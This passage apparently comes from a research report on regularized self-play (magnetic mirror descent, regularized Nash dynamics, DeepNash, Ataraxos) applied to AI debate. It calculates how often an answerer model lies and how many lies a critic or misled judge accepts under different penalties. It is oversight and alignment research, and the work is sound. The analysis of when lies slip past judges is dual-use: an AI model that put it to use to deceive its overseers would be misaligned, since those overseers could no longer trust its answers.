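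In the challenge game with c = 1, the answerer lies 25% of the time at the Nash equilibrium, and the critic challenges 25% of the time. If the critic challenges with probability q, lying earns the answerer 1 − 4q more than honesty. If the answerer lies with probability ℓ, challenging earns the critic 4ℓ − 1 more than accepting. While the critic challenges less than a quarter of the time, the answerer lies more often. Once the answerer lies more than a quarter of the time, the critic challenges more often, until lying earns less than honesty. The answerer then becomes more honest, the critic challenges less, and the cycle repeats.

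Suppose the pair starts with 10% lies and 50% challenges and takes very small steps. We calculate that the lying rate ℓ then swings between 5% and 58% throughout training. It averages 25% over each cycle, because the critic's log-odds of challenging change in proportion to 4ℓ − 1 and return to their starting value at the end of the cycle. The average strategy is therefore a Nash strategy, but a developer who deploys the latest policy could get any lying rate in that range.

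Larger steps drive the policies farther from the equilibrium. Each player replies to the policy the opponent had before the update, so both overshoot. If the Nash equilibrium gives every action some probability, as it does here, KL(equilibrium‖current policy), summed over the two players, grows with every update. At η = 0.1, a small circuit around the equilibrium takes about 84 updates and ends about 27% farther from it than it began.

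A penalty for moving away from a reference strategy pulls each player toward that reference, whatever the opponent does. With small enough steps, this pull outweighs the overshoot, so the players' strategies spiral in to the anchored equilibrium.

### The update

Sokota and colleagues call their algorithm magnetic mirror descent, and the reference policy its magnet. They write α for the penalty strength τ. At step t, each player picks the policy π that maximizes

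Σ π(a)Q_t(a) − τ·KL(π‖μ) − (1/η)·KL(π‖π_t),

where π_t is the player's current policy. The penalty for leaving the magnet μ determines where training ends. The penalty for leaving π_t only limits the size of each step, and it vanishes once the policy stops changing.

If we drop the magnet, we get the plain update, which cycles. If we instead drop the limit on step size, each player jumps straight to its penalized best reply. In the challenge game at τ = 0.1, two players who did this would keep jumping past the equilibrium and never settle.

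The maximization has a closed form:

π_{t+1}(a) is proportional to [π_t(a)·μ(a)^(ητ)·exp(ηQ_t(a))]^(1/(1+ητ)).

With two actions, it is easier to follow the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Let ΔQ be the difference between the two payoffs and let w = 1/(1 + ητ). Then

new log-odds = w·(current log-odds) + (1 − w)·(reference log-odds + ΔQ/τ).

The last bracket is the penalized best reply from the second section, so each update moves the player a fixed fraction of the way toward it. Sokota et al. also show that the algorithm is equivalent to plain mirror descent with the penalty included in the payoffs and a step size of η/(1 + ητ). The magnet therefore adds no computation to an update.

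### A run on the two-answer game

In the two-answer game, ΔQ in favour of honesty is always g, so the updates always have the same target, the reference's log-odds of honesty plus g/τ. If the reference lies 10% of the time, with g = 0.2 and τ = 0.1, the target is log 9 + 2 ≈ 4.20, which corresponds to a lying rate of 1.5%.

Suppose both debaters start by lying half the time, which is a log-odds of 0, and use η = 2.5. Then w = 0.8, and each update moves the log-odds a fifth of the remaining distance to 4.20. After the first three updates, the log-odds are 0.84, 1.51 and 2.05. We calculated the lying rates in the table from these rules, with and without the magnet.

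| Updates | g = 0.2, magnet | g = 0.2, no magnet | g = −0.1, magnet | g = −0.1, no magnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 30% | 38% | 44% | 56% |
| 2 | 18% | 27% | 39% | 62% |
| 5 | 5.6% | 7.6% | 31% | 78% |
| 10 | 2.3% | 0.7% | 26% | 92% |
| 20 | 1.6% | 0.005% | 23% | 99% |
| Limit | 1.5% | 0% | 23% | 100% |

The plain update doesn't cycle here, because neither debater's best choice depends on what the other does. With a good judge, adding the magnet reduces lying faster at first than the plain update does, since the reference policy is more honest than the starting policy. The limiting rates of lying match the anchored and Nash rates in the fourth section.

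The limit doesn't depend on the debaters' starting policies. A developer could start training with a model that lies half the time and still reach the equilibrium for the 10% reference, as long as the penalty uses that reference.

### The convergence guarantee and the cost of a weak penalty

Let D_t be the divergence KL(equilibrium‖current policy), added up over the two players, where the equilibrium is now the anchored one. For a game written as a payoff table, let L be the largest payoff in absolute value. Sokota and colleagues proved that if η ≤ τ/L², then

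D_{t+1} ≤ D_t/(1 + ητ).

The divergence thus shrinks by at least a constant factor at every update. The guarantee covers the latest policies, so nobody has to store and average old ones. It holds for any magnet that gives every action some probability, including a mostly honest one, and it extends to games with many moves if the penalty applies to whole plans. It assumes each player knows the exact payoff of every action against the opponent's current policy.

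The condition on η comes from the overshoot. In the proof, replying to an outdated opponent adds an error of at most η²L² times the divergence between the new policies and the equilibrium. The magnet's pull offsets up to ητ times the same divergence, which is enough to cancel the error when η²L² ≤ ητ, the stated condition.

A weaker penalty therefore slows training both by weakening the pull and by requiring smaller steps. At the largest allowed step, the factor is 1 + τ²/L², so the number of updates needed grows as 1/τ². In the challenge game, where L = 2, reducing the divergence a thousandfold takes at most about 2,800 updates at τ = 0.1, 276,000 at τ = 0.01 and 28 million at τ = 0.001.

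These numbers are upper bounds, but in the challenge game with c = 1, the number of updates needed near the equilibrium also grows as 1/τ². Even with the best possible step size, it is about 39,000 at τ = 0.01. In the example of prover-estimator debate in the third section, τ had to be about 0.0002 even under favourable assumptions. With payoffs of at most 1, the guarantee would then require up to 170 million updates, each using the exact payoff of every strategy.

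### Tests against known solutions

In 2022, Sokota and colleagues first tested the algorithm on four games taken from single turns of a two-player version of Diplomacy, a board game in which players move at the same time. The games had between 4 and 50 actions per player. An existing value network supplied the payoffs, and a separate solver computed the exact quantal response equilibria. Magnetic mirror descent converged to these equilibria exponentially fast. It needed fewer updates than two algorithms by Cen and colleagues when each algorithm used the largest step its theory allowed. All three converged faster with even larger steps.

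Debaters don't see exact payoffs, so a second test is more relevant to them. Each player sampled one action, saw only its own payoff and had to estimate the rest. No theorem covered this case, but the algorithm converged over 30 runs per setting. It did better than the other two algorithms at penalty strengths from 0.05 to 0.2, but at 0.5 one of the others did best in three of the four games.

They also tested the algorithm on four small card, dice and board games. In Kuhn poker and a 2×2 version of Dark Hex, where players try to connect two sides of a board without seeing each other's stones, it again approached the exact equilibrium exponentially fast. Liar's Dice and Leduc poker, with roughly 8,000 and 9,000 positions, were too large for the solver, so they measured how much either player could still gain by changing strategy, after subtracting the penalty. This gain also shrank exponentially.

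All of these tests used a uniform magnet, so they are evidence about speed and stability, not about lying.

### Annealing the penalty

With a fixed penalty, the algorithm stops at the anchored equilibrium. Holeček and Lisý (2026) describe this as a drawback in *NashDreamer* because exploitability then never falls to zero. A developer can get closer to Nash play by annealing the penalty (lowering it gradually during training).

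The theorem suggests how fast τ can fall. Suppose η = τ/L² and L = 1. Then each update divides the divergence by at least 1 + τ². If τ = 1/√t at update t, the product of these factors after T updates is about T, so the guaranteed reduction grows without limit. If τ = 1/t, the product never exceeds 3.7. This is our own calculation, and it ignores how the equilibrium moves as τ falls.

In the card, dice and board games, Sokota and his co-authors lowered both τ and η as 1/√t. They compared the result with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), the standard method for solving poker-like games, which keeps regret low at every decision point and outputs an average strategy. Magnetic mirror descent matched or beat basic CFR, but an improved version, CFR+, did best. In the Diplomacy games, regret minimization was ahead at first, and annealed magnetic mirror descent tended to catch up later. When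 players saw only sampled payoffs, regret minimization generally did better.

They had no proof that the annealed version converges, and listed finding one as future work. They also tried keeping τ fixed and moving the magnet slowly toward the policy, which seemed to converge faster in some games.

Lowering the penalty τ without also lowering the step size η is risky, because a step size that was safe at the start eventually violates the condition η ≤ τ/L². This may be why learning became unstable in Leal's Kuhn poker runs when the penalty was as low as 0.25.

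### Deep self-play

To train neural networks, Sokota and colleagues modified proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update. They trained on 3×3 Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, in which players can't see each other's marks. The penalty strength and step size fell in proportion to 1/√t, each reaching 0.05 after ten million game steps.

The games were too large to compute exploitability exactly, so the researchers trained a separate network to beat each finished policy. The table gives that network's average score, where 1 means it always won and 0 means it broke even. Neural fictitious self-play, an older method, trains against an average of past opponents.

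| Policy | Dark Hex | Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic mirror descent | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Neural fictitious self-play | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| PPO with default settings | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Uniformly random moves | 0.74 | 0.78 |

The scores are averages over five training runs for each learning method. They may understate the true exploitability, because a stronger opponent might have found more weaknesses. The comparison may also have been unfair to the competing methods, which ran with default settings.

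Later work confirmed the second worry. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) provides code that computes exploitability exactly for five games with millions of decision points each. It compares seven algorithms over 7,000 training runs, trying 50 settings of each algorithm on every game and then rerunning the best five from scratch. PPO, a related method called phasic policy gradient, and magnetic mirror descent performed about equally well, and no other method beat them.

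So the poor PPO result of 2022 probably came from its settings. Rudolph and colleagues note that PPO normally runs with a much smaller entropy bonus than magnetic mirror descent needs in such games, and they started all three methods from the larger value. An entropy bonus pulls the policy toward a uniform magnet, and PPO already limits its step size, so a well-tuned PPO has both ingredients of magnetic mirror descent. They caution that four of the five games resemble one another and that the algorithms were still improving when training stopped.

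A developer training debaters may not need a special algorithm, because PPO with a KL penalty toward an honest reference is already close to magnetic mirror descent. But the penalty may have to be stronger than is usual for a model trained without an opponent.

### Stratego and Generals.io

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, used the same ideas in Ataraxos, a program for Stratego. In this board game, each player hides the types of 40 pieces, and there are more than 10³³ possible arrangements. Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and keep exploiting it. Training cost less than $8,000 and took about a thirtieth as many games as DeepNash, DeepMind's earlier Stratego program.

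Its designers attribute the result mainly to lowering the penalty and the update size together. When they lowered the penalty too slowly, the program stayed weak. When they lowered it too fast, the program improved quickly at first, but its play became too predictable, after which it learned little and was often easy to exploit. For moves, the magnet picks a random movable piece and then a random legal move for it.

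Before each move, Ataraxos also estimates the value of its options by simulation, then applies one step of magnetic mirror descent to the current decision. Its developers measured the effect of each penalty in this step with Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of games.

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| No search | 2095 |
| Search with both penalties | 2218 |
| Search without the pull toward the magnet | 2174 |
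| Search without the pull toward the trained policy | 1733 |

Removing the pull toward the trained policy made search much worse than no search at all. The simulated opponent plays like Ataraxos itself, so an unrestricted search exploits quirks that other opponents don't share. The magnet mattered less here, as expected, since a single step can't cycle, and the uncertainty ranges with and without it overlap. A debater that searches for arguments by simulating its opponent would also risk exploiting quirks that its real opponent doesn't share.

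Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network for a real-time strategy game with hidden information. They used plain policy-gradient self-play for seven days on four graphics processors, with only wins and losses as rewards. The network beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. A running average of the network's weights played better than the latest weights. Averaging can therefore still help in practice, and it needs far fewer resources when it requires only one extra set of weights. Neither program's record against people measures its exploitability, since a dedicated opponent might find a weakness that no person has found.

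### Preference training of language models

Developers can also use self-play to train language models on the preference game of Munos and colleagues from the fourth section, in which two policies compete to give the answer that people would prefer. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) applies magnetic mirror descent to this game because plain mirror descent converges only on average, and deploying an average of many large models would be expensive. With magnetic mirror descent, the policy itself converges, so developers can deploy just the final model.

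They regard the anchored equilibrium as a flaw because it reflects the reference as well as people's preferences. They therefore periodically replace the magnet with the latest solution, which leads to the Nash equilibrium of the original game. That is the right choice if the developer's goal is to satisfy those preferences. If the preference model is easily misled, a developer would want to keep the original reference as the magnet.

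Other methods drop the magnet or use it differently. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent (2025)* uses an "optimistic" update, which uses the latest payoffs to predict the next ones and so reduces overshooting without a reference. *Towards General Preference Alignment (2026)* combines an optimistic update with a KL penalty toward a reference, for image-generation models.

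*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) doesn't change the model's weights. For each prompt, its algorithm draws N answers from a reference model, has a preference model compare them in pairs, and runs a form of mirror descent over them. The final policy can only choose among these N answers, so the reference limits the outcome even without a magnet. With N = 64, an answer that the reference gives one time in a thousand has only a 6% chance of being in the sample, however strongly the preference model would favour it.

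## Regularized Nash dynamics and DeepNash, where the reference moves

With a fixed reference and a fixed penalty, training stops at the anchored equilibrium. A developer who wants Nash play can weaken the penalty, but then training needs many more, smaller steps. Regularized Nash dynamics instead keeps the penalty strong and moves the reference. DeepMind used it to train DeepNash, its Stratego program.

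### The three steps

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes a loop that can start from any reference giving every action nonzero probability.

1. Change the rewards. Whenever a player takes action a, subtract τ·log(π(a)/μ(a)) from its reward and add the same amount to its opponent's.
2. Let both players learn in the changed game until their policies settle.
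3. Make the settled policies the new references and return to step 1.

Suppose a debater's reference lies 10% of the time, the debater currently lies half the time, and τ = 0.1. Each lie lowers its reward by 0.1·log 5 ≈ 0.16, and each honest answer raises it by 0.1·log 1.8 ≈ 0.06. On average the debater loses about 0.05, which is τ times the divergence of 0.51 nats calculated in the first section. The opponent gains whatever the debater loses, so the changed game is still zero-sum. A's average reward in this game is the S of the second section. The policies in step 2 therefore settle at the anchored equilibrium for the current reference.

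### Why the policies settle

In step 2 the players follow the replicator dynamics, a model of learning from evolutionary game theory in which an action's probability grows in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the player's average reward. This is the previous section's plain update with infinitely small steps, and without a penalty it cycles. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) extended the cycling result to games with many moves and hidden information, and proved that suitable changes to the reward make the players converge.

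The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling until the system comes to rest. Let (x̂, ŷ) be the anchored equilibrium and (x, y) the current policies, and define

H = KL(x̂‖x) + KL(ŷ‖y).

Differentiating H along the replicator dynamics gives

dH/dt = −τH − [S(x̂, y) − S(x, ŷ)].

The bracket is never negative, because B can't lower S below its equilibrium value while A plays x̂, and A can't raise it above that value while B plays ŷ. H therefore shrinks at least as fast as exp(−τt) from any starting policies that give every action some probability. Without a penalty, the first term is zero. If the Nash equilibrium also uses every action, the bracket is zero too, so H stays constant and the policies cycle forever.

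### Why the sequence reaches Nash play

Let (x_k, y_k) be the policies after k updates of the reference, and let (x\*, y\*) be any Nash equilibrium of the original game. We can measure how far the policies are from this equilibrium by D_k = KL(x\*‖x_k) + KL(y\*‖y_k), and how much they changed in the latest update by M_k = KL(x_k‖x_{k−1}) + KL(y_k‖y_{k−1}).

As the second section showed, any policy π′ falls short of the penalized best reply π by exactly τ·KL(π′‖π). Applying this to x\* against y_k and to y\* against x_k, and adding the two equations, gives

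D_k = D_{k−1} − M_k − [u(x\*, y_k) − u(x_k, y\*)]/τ.

A Nash strategy guarantees at least the value of the game, so this bracket is never negative either. The distance to every Nash equilibrium therefore falls by at least M_k at each update. Since the distance can't fall below zero, the moves must shrink toward zero. If an update doesn't move the reference, the exponential tilt has changed nothing, so every action earns the same against the opponent and the reference is already a Nash equilibrium.

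Perolat and colleagues state the result for games with a single Nash equilibrium, where the distance falls to zero. The 2020 paper recovers the original equilibrium "when it is interior", meaning it gives every action some probability. A fully honest equilibrium isn't interior, but the inequality above doesn't need that condition as long as the reference sometimes plays each action the Nash equilibrium uses.

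The same equation holds with any other pair of strategies in place of (x\*, y\*). Putting in best replies and adding up the first k updates, we find that the average of the k settled pairs has exploitability of at most

(τ/k)·[log(1/μ(a\*)) + log(1/ν(b\*))],

where a\* and b\* are the best replies to that average. This is the bound from the third section with τ/k in place of τ. There, prover-estimator debate needed a τ of about 0.0002, and magnetic mirror descent could need up to 170 million updates to get there. With τ = 0.1 and 500 references, the bound is the same. If we count a policy as settled once its divergence has fallen a thousandfold, each reference takes about 700 updates, or 350,000 in total.

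The DeepNash paper illustrates the method on matching pennies with τ = 0.2. Both players start from a reference that puts probability 0.999 on heads. In the first settled pair, one player plays heads with probability 0.896 and the other with probability 0.263. Using payoffs of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, we reproduced these values to within 0.001 and calculated the rest of the table.

| Reference updates | Matching player's heads | Other player's heads | Total KL from Nash play (nats) |
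|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 5.52 |
| 1 | 90% | 26% | 0.62 |
| 2 | 47% | 39% | 0.03 |
| 3 | 48% | 50% | 0.001 |

With a fixed reference at this penalty, the players would stay in the second row.

### What happens to an honest reference

In the two-answer game, each update adds g/τ to the log-odds of honesty, so k updates have the same effect as one anchored equilibrium with penalty τ/k. If τ = 0.1 and the initial reference lies 10% of the time, the lying rate with a good judge (g = 0.2) is 1.5% after one update and 0.2% after two. Moving the reference also helps when the judge barely favours honesty (g = 0.01), with the lying rate falling from 9.1% after one update to 1% after 24.

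With a misled judge (g = −0.1), lying rises to 23% after one update, 45% after two and 94% after five. The penalty is as strong at the fifth update as at the first, but by then it pulls toward a policy that lies 86% of the time. If g = 0, honesty and lying have the same payoff, and the reference policy keeps lying 10% of the time.

For the judge with a margin of 0.2 on nine questions in ten and −0.1 on the tenth, the overall lying rate is 3.7% after one update, 4.7% after two and 9.4% after five. If τ is 1 instead, the rate is lowest after 12 updates, at about 3.6%. The number of updates therefore matters in the same way as the strength of a fixed penalty, and a developer would have to know when to stop updating.

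In the challenge game with c = 0, a moving reference does better than a fixed one with a weaker penalty. In the table, the answerer starts out lying 2% of the time and the critic starts out challenging 2% of the time, with τ = 0.1.

| Reference updates | Lying rate | Challenge rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 9.8% | 28% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 39% |
| 3 | 0.19% | 41% |
| 4 | 0.02% | 41% |

If the references stayed fixed and τ fell to 0.025, the answerer would still lie 2.7% of the time. A fixed reference keeps pulling the critic back toward challenging only 2% of the time, so the answerer must lie often enough to make challenging worthwhile. With a moving reference, the critic starts each round from the challenge rate it has learned. That rate ends well above one third, where lying has a lower expected payoff than honesty, so lying fades exponentially. The limit is a Nash equilibrium, but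 not the one nearest the original references, in which the critic challenges exactly a third of the time.

### Fixed, trailing and replaced references

A reference can also trail the policy, moving slightly toward it after every training step. We calculated the effect in the two-answer game with the misled judge, using magnetic mirror descent with τ = 0.1 and η = 2.5. The debaters start at the 10% reference. The trailing reference moves its log-odds 1% of the way toward the policy's at each step, while the replaced reference is set equal to the policy every 20 steps.

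| Training steps | Fixed | Trailing | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 23% | 25% | 23% |
| 100 | 23% | 42% | 94% |
| 500 | 23% | 97% | 100% |

With the good judge, the lying rates after 100 steps are 1.5%, 0.26% and 0.0006%. Trailing only delays the outcome, for better or worse.

At the other extreme, a reference that is reset to the current policy after every step only limits the size of each step, so the policies still cycle in games such as matching pennies. The reference must therefore move slowly enough for the policies to nearly converge before it changes much.

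In 2022, Sokota and colleagues tried a trailing magnet with a constant penalty and step size. In small card, dice and board games, the latest policies still approached Nash play, and the method performed about as well as basic counterfactual regret minimization or better. In their comparison on Leduc poker, the 2020 paper's method had a best exploitability of about 0.08 after 200,000 iterations, and magnetic mirror descent reached that level in fewer than 1,000.

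The theory is weaker for a trailing reference. Regularized Nash dynamics has a convergence proof, but Holeček and Lisý wrote in 2026 that they knew of no convergence results for magnetic mirror descent when the magnet changes or the penalty shrinks during training. The argument above would also cover magnetic mirror descent if it reached each anchored equilibrium exactly before the magnet moved. No practical run does that, and a trailing magnet keeps moving throughout training.

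Their experiments compare a moving reference with a fixed one. They trained networks with regularized Nash dynamics and with magnetic mirror descent, whose reference, called the magnet, stayed uniform. They then trained opponents to exploit each network. In a 13-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, the estimated exploitability was 0.36 with the moving reference and 0.73 with the fixed one. In a small version of Battleship, it was 1.16 with the moving reference and 1.02 with the fixed one, a difference within the spread between training runs. These estimates are lower bounds on exploitability. They also used generic settings for magnetic mirror descent and did not tune them for each game.

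### Moving references in preference training

Methods for training language models on human preferences also differ in whether the reference moves. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos et al.) keeps it fixed, while Magnetic Preference Optimization replaces it periodically. Trust-region variants of preference training also move the reference, either by copying the current weights into it at intervals or by blending them in gradually.

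When the reference moves, the KL penalty is a poor measure of how far a model has drifted from the original. In the example with the misled judge, the policy after the fifth update is 0.04 nats from its latest reference but 1.96 nats from the original one. A developer who moves the reference should therefore keep a copy of the original model and also measure the divergence from it.

### DeepNash

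Stratego has about 10⁵³⁵ game states, far too many to list in a table, so DeepNash uses a neural network. It learned where to place its pieces and how to move them by playing against itself, without any human games, and it doesn't search ahead when choosing moves. The penalty strength stayed at 0.2, and training replaced the reference every 10,000 learning steps at first and less often later. Training blended the old and new penalties over the first half of each period to avoid a sudden change in the rewards. It ran for up to 7.21 million steps of 768 games each, or about 5.5 billion games.

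The network may not fully converge before the reference moves, and it learns from sampled games instead of exact payoffs, so the proof doesn't guarantee that DeepNash reached a Nash equilibrium. Perolat and colleagues also couldn't compute its exploitability, because finding a best reply in Stratego is too hard.

In April 2022, DeepNash played on Gravon, an online platform where some of the strongest Stratego players compete. It won 42 of 50 ranked matches (84%) and reached third place in both the 2022 and the all-time rankings. It also won at least 97% of its games against each of eight existing Stratego programs. It lost 2.1% of its games against one of them, Celsius1.1, mostly when that program gambled on capturing pieces early, which occasionally worked. Even an exact Nash strategy can lose such games, because it guarantees only the average result.

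DeepNash also learned to bluff. In one match it chased an opponent's strong piece with a Scout, one of the weakest pieces, as if the Scout were its strongest. The opponent tried to trap the Scout and lost a valuable Spy. Bluffing helps in Stratego, so we should expect a method that approaches Nash play to find it. If a debate judge rewards a misleading argument, we should expect the method to find that argument too, even if the first reference almost never used it.

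### Removing unlikely mistakes

The softmax function gives every legal move some probability, so DeepNash occasionally made moves that lost a winning position. A patient opponent could exploit this by making harmless moves until DeepNash made a mistake. If a player blunders on one move in a thousand, the probability of at least one blunder in 1,000 moves is 63%.

Perolat and colleagues dealt with this by dropping every move with a probability below 3%, rescaling the others, and rounding the probabilities to a coarse grid. They did this in a final phase of training and in actual play. They also used a two-move lookahead to remove moves that seemed certain to make the position worse, which affected fewer than 1.5% of turns on Gravon.

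In the two-answer game, the same threshold would reduce a 1.5% lying rate to zero but leave the 23% rate under a misled judge unchanged. After six updates with that judge, the debater is honest only 2.2% of the time, so thresholding would make it lie every time.

The result also depends on what counts as one action. Suppose a debater divides 96% of its probability evenly among 48 wordings of the truth and gives 4% to one wording of a lie. Each true wording has probability 2%, so a 3% threshold deletes all of them and leaves only the lie. To prevent this, a developer would have to group answers by meaning before applying the threshold, which requires a reliable way to tell when two answers make the same claim.

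Thresholding can't fix a network that gives bad moves a high probability. Kubíček, Burch and Lisý (2023), in *Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games*, give an example from a small version of Battleships. In a position where only five squares were worth shooting at, a network trained for three days with regularized Nash dynamics chose one of them less than 45% of the time. Adding look-ahead search during play improved match results in Goofspiel and Battleships. In the two games small enough for exploitability to be measured, the search lowered it or left it the same.

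### What has surpassed DeepNash

Ataraxos, described in the previous section, has surpassed DeepNash at Stratego. It lowered the penalty gradually instead of repeatedly replacing the reference. Straka and colleagues' Generals.io network didn't use a moving reference either, and it ranked first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the game's public ladder.

An algorithm that plays well against experts can also fail to exploit weak opponents. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) reports 1,000-round matches between regularized Nash dynamics and 43 programs, most of them from old competitions. Regularized Nash dynamics was hard to exploit, but its average score was close to zero, about the same as playing at random. The best of the old programs finished an average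 of 288 rounds ahead because it predicted its opponents' habits.

A critic trained this way might likewise miss easy lies. In the challenge game above, the critic ends up challenging 41% of answers. Against an answerer who always lies, it would earn about 0.23 per answer, while a critic who adapted and challenged every time would earn 2.

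## Unequal penalties on the two debaters

In the worked examples so far, both debaters have paid the same charge per nat. A developer could instead hold the answerer near an honest reference and leave the critic free to hunt for flaws, or do the reverse. With a penalty strength τ_A for player A and τ_B for player B, the saddle-point function from the second section becomes

S(x, y) = u(x, y) − τ_A·KL(x‖μ) + τ_B·KL(y‖ν).

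The third section's bound on how much a player can gain by switching to a best reply still holds if that player's own penalty strength replaces the shared τ. A player without a penalty already plays a best reply, so all the exploitability comes from the penalized player.

We can also bound the payoff that a penalty costs a player. Let v be the value of the game and x\* a Nash strategy for A. A can't raise S by switching to x\*, and B's penalty is the same before and after the switch. Since x\* earns at least v against any opponent,

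u(x, y) ≥ v − τ_A·KL(x\*‖μ).

The same argument for B gives u(x, y) ≤ v + τ_B·KL(y\*‖ν). So a penalized debater falls short of its value by at most its own τ times the KL divergence of a Nash strategy from its reference, and a debater with no penalty gets at least its value.

In the two-answer game, neither debater's lying rate affects the other's, so unequal penalties only change who wins. Suppose the judge is misled (g = −0.1), A is penalized with τ = 0.1 for deviating from a reference policy that lies 10% of the time, and B is not penalized. A then lies 23% of the time and B always lies. B wins 58% of the debates because it lies more often.

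### Penalizing one side of the challenge game

In the challenge game, a penalty on one player also changes how the other plays. The table gives our calculations for reference policies that lie 2% of the time and challenge 2% of the time.

| False-alarm cost c | Answerer's τ | Critic's τ | Answerer lies | Critic challenges | Accepted lies, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 9.8% | 28% | 7% |
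| 0 | none | 0.1 | 10.7% | 33% | 7% |
| 0 | 0.1 | none | about 0 | 100% | about 0 |
| 1 | none | none | 25% | 25% | 19% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 33% | 9% | 30% |
| 1 | none | 0.2 | 39% | 25% | 29% |
| 1 | 0.2 | none | 25% | 11% | 22% |
| 1 | 0.5 | none | 13% | 0% | 13% |

When c = 0 and only the critic is penalized, the answerer mixes lies with honest answers only if the critic challenges exactly a third of the time. By the critic's equation in the fourth section, the answerer must lie 10.7% of the time to move the critic that far from its 2% reference. Penalizing the answerer too, with its honest reference, lowers the lying rate by less than a percentage point. If the critic's τ is above 0.94, even constant lying can't raise the challenge rate to a third, so the answerer always lies.

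When only the answerer is penalized, the critic's best reply to any chance of lying is to challenge. The critic therefore challenges every answer, a lie earns 2 less than an honest answer, and the answerer lies about four times in 100 billion.

At c = 1, an answerer penalized for departing from a reference policy that lies 2% of the time still lies 25% of the time at equilibrium, the same as without a penalty. This is because an unpenalized critic is indifferent between challenging and not challenging only at that rate. The critic instead challenges less often, which makes lying attractive enough to raise the answerer's lying rate from the reference's 2% to 25%. At τ_A = 0.2, the critic's challenge rate drops from 25% to 11%.

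In a mixed equilibrium, each debater's mix depends on what would make the other indifferent, so a penalty on one debater changes the other's behavior. This is why a τ of 0.2 on the critic alone leaves the critic's challenge rate at the Nash value of 25% but raises the answerer's lying rate to 39%.

The penalty on the answerer even does some harm here. The answerer lies as often as before, but the critic catches fewer of the lies, so accepted lies rise from 19% to 22% of all answers. Above τ_A ≈ 0.36, the critic would need a negative challenge rate to keep the answerer's lying rate at 25%, so it never challenges. From there on, the penalty lowers the lying rate, to 13% at τ_A = 0.5, but every lie is accepted. Accepted lies fall below their unpenalized share of answers only once τ_A passes about 0.41.

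### When a free critic helps

When the critic has no penalty and loses nothing for false alarms (c = 0), it nearly eliminates lying by challenging every answer, so its challenges don't show the developer which answers are false. At c = 1, still without a penalty, it is more selective, but a quarter of the answers are lies. A small loss for false alarms works better than either. At c = 0.1 with both penalties at 0.2, the answerer lies 18% of the time. Removing the critic's penalty lowers this to 3%, and the critic challenges 29% of answers.

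All of these cases assume that the judge sides with the critic only when the answer is a lie. Now suppose the critic can persuade the judge to reject a true answer, so that the critic gains 1 and the answerer loses 1 when an honest answer is challenged (c = −1). With both penalties at 0.5, the answerer lies 7% of the time and the critic challenges 17% of answers. Without a penalty, the critic challenges every answer. Lying drops to 0.3%, but the judge also rejects every honest answer, so the lying rate alone would make removing the critic's penalty look like an improvement.

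A free critic helps when the judge is hard to fool and punishes false challenges, but not so heavily that the critic lets many lies through. When the judge is easy to fool, penalizing the critic for straying from a reference policy that seldom objects protects true answers. It also protects false ones, as the fourth section showed, so the developer needs to know which error the judge makes more often. The developer can also constrain the critic by limiting how many words it may use.

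### Theory for players with different penalties

The uniqueness and convergence results mostly survive unequal penalties. Leonardos and colleagues study smooth Q-learning, in which each player keeps a running estimate of what its actions earn and plays the logit rule on those estimates, with its own noise level. For two players in a zero-sum game, the divergence of current play from equilibrium, KL(p‖x) summed over the players, falls at the rate

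Σ τ_k·[KL(p_k‖x_k) + KL(x_k‖p_k)],

where p_k is player k's equilibrium strategy and x_k its current one. If every τ_k is positive, play converges exponentially fast to the one equilibrium. A player without a penalty adds nothing to the sum.

Penalizing only one player may be enough to make play converge. In a lopsided version of matching pennies, Leonardos and colleagues found that play cycled when neither player had a penalty but converged when only one did. When the penalty was large, the unpenalized player could end up always choosing the same action, much like the silent critic above. In our challenge game with c = 1, penalizing only the critic also removes the cycle, but play near equilibrium converges half as fast as when both players have the same penalty.

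With more players, this can fail. Leonardos and colleagues simulated a network game of seven players, each trying to match one neighbour and mismatch the other. When only three of the seven had penalties, different runs ended with different strategies, and even one of the penalized players got different payoffs from run to run. The penalties did not fix the strategies of two free players who were far from any penalized one. In a debate, the free debater always plays directly against the penalized one. The penalized debater's equilibrium strategy is always unique, because its worst-case payoff over the opponent's replies, minus the penalty, is strictly concave. The free debater's strategy may not be unique. In the two-answer game with g = 0, for example, a free debater can lie with any probability.

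Equal penalties don't mean equal constraint, either. With both penalties at 0.1 and c = 0, the answerer ends up 0.08 nats from its reference and the critic 0.51. *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games* (2010) derives the logit rule by fixing each player's expected payoff and choosing the most random strategy that achieves it, which gives each player a separate noise level. A developer could similarly fix how far each debater may move from its reference and calculate each τ from that limit.

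Separate penalties for the two debaters allow more equilibria than a shared one. For the matching pennies game with a prize of 10, Goeree and colleagues show that equal noise for both players allows only a curve of equilibria, running from 50-50 play to the Nash mix, while separate noise levels allow a region. They prefer a single level because experimenters assign the roles at random. That reason doesn't apply to a developer, since the answerer and critic do different jobs.

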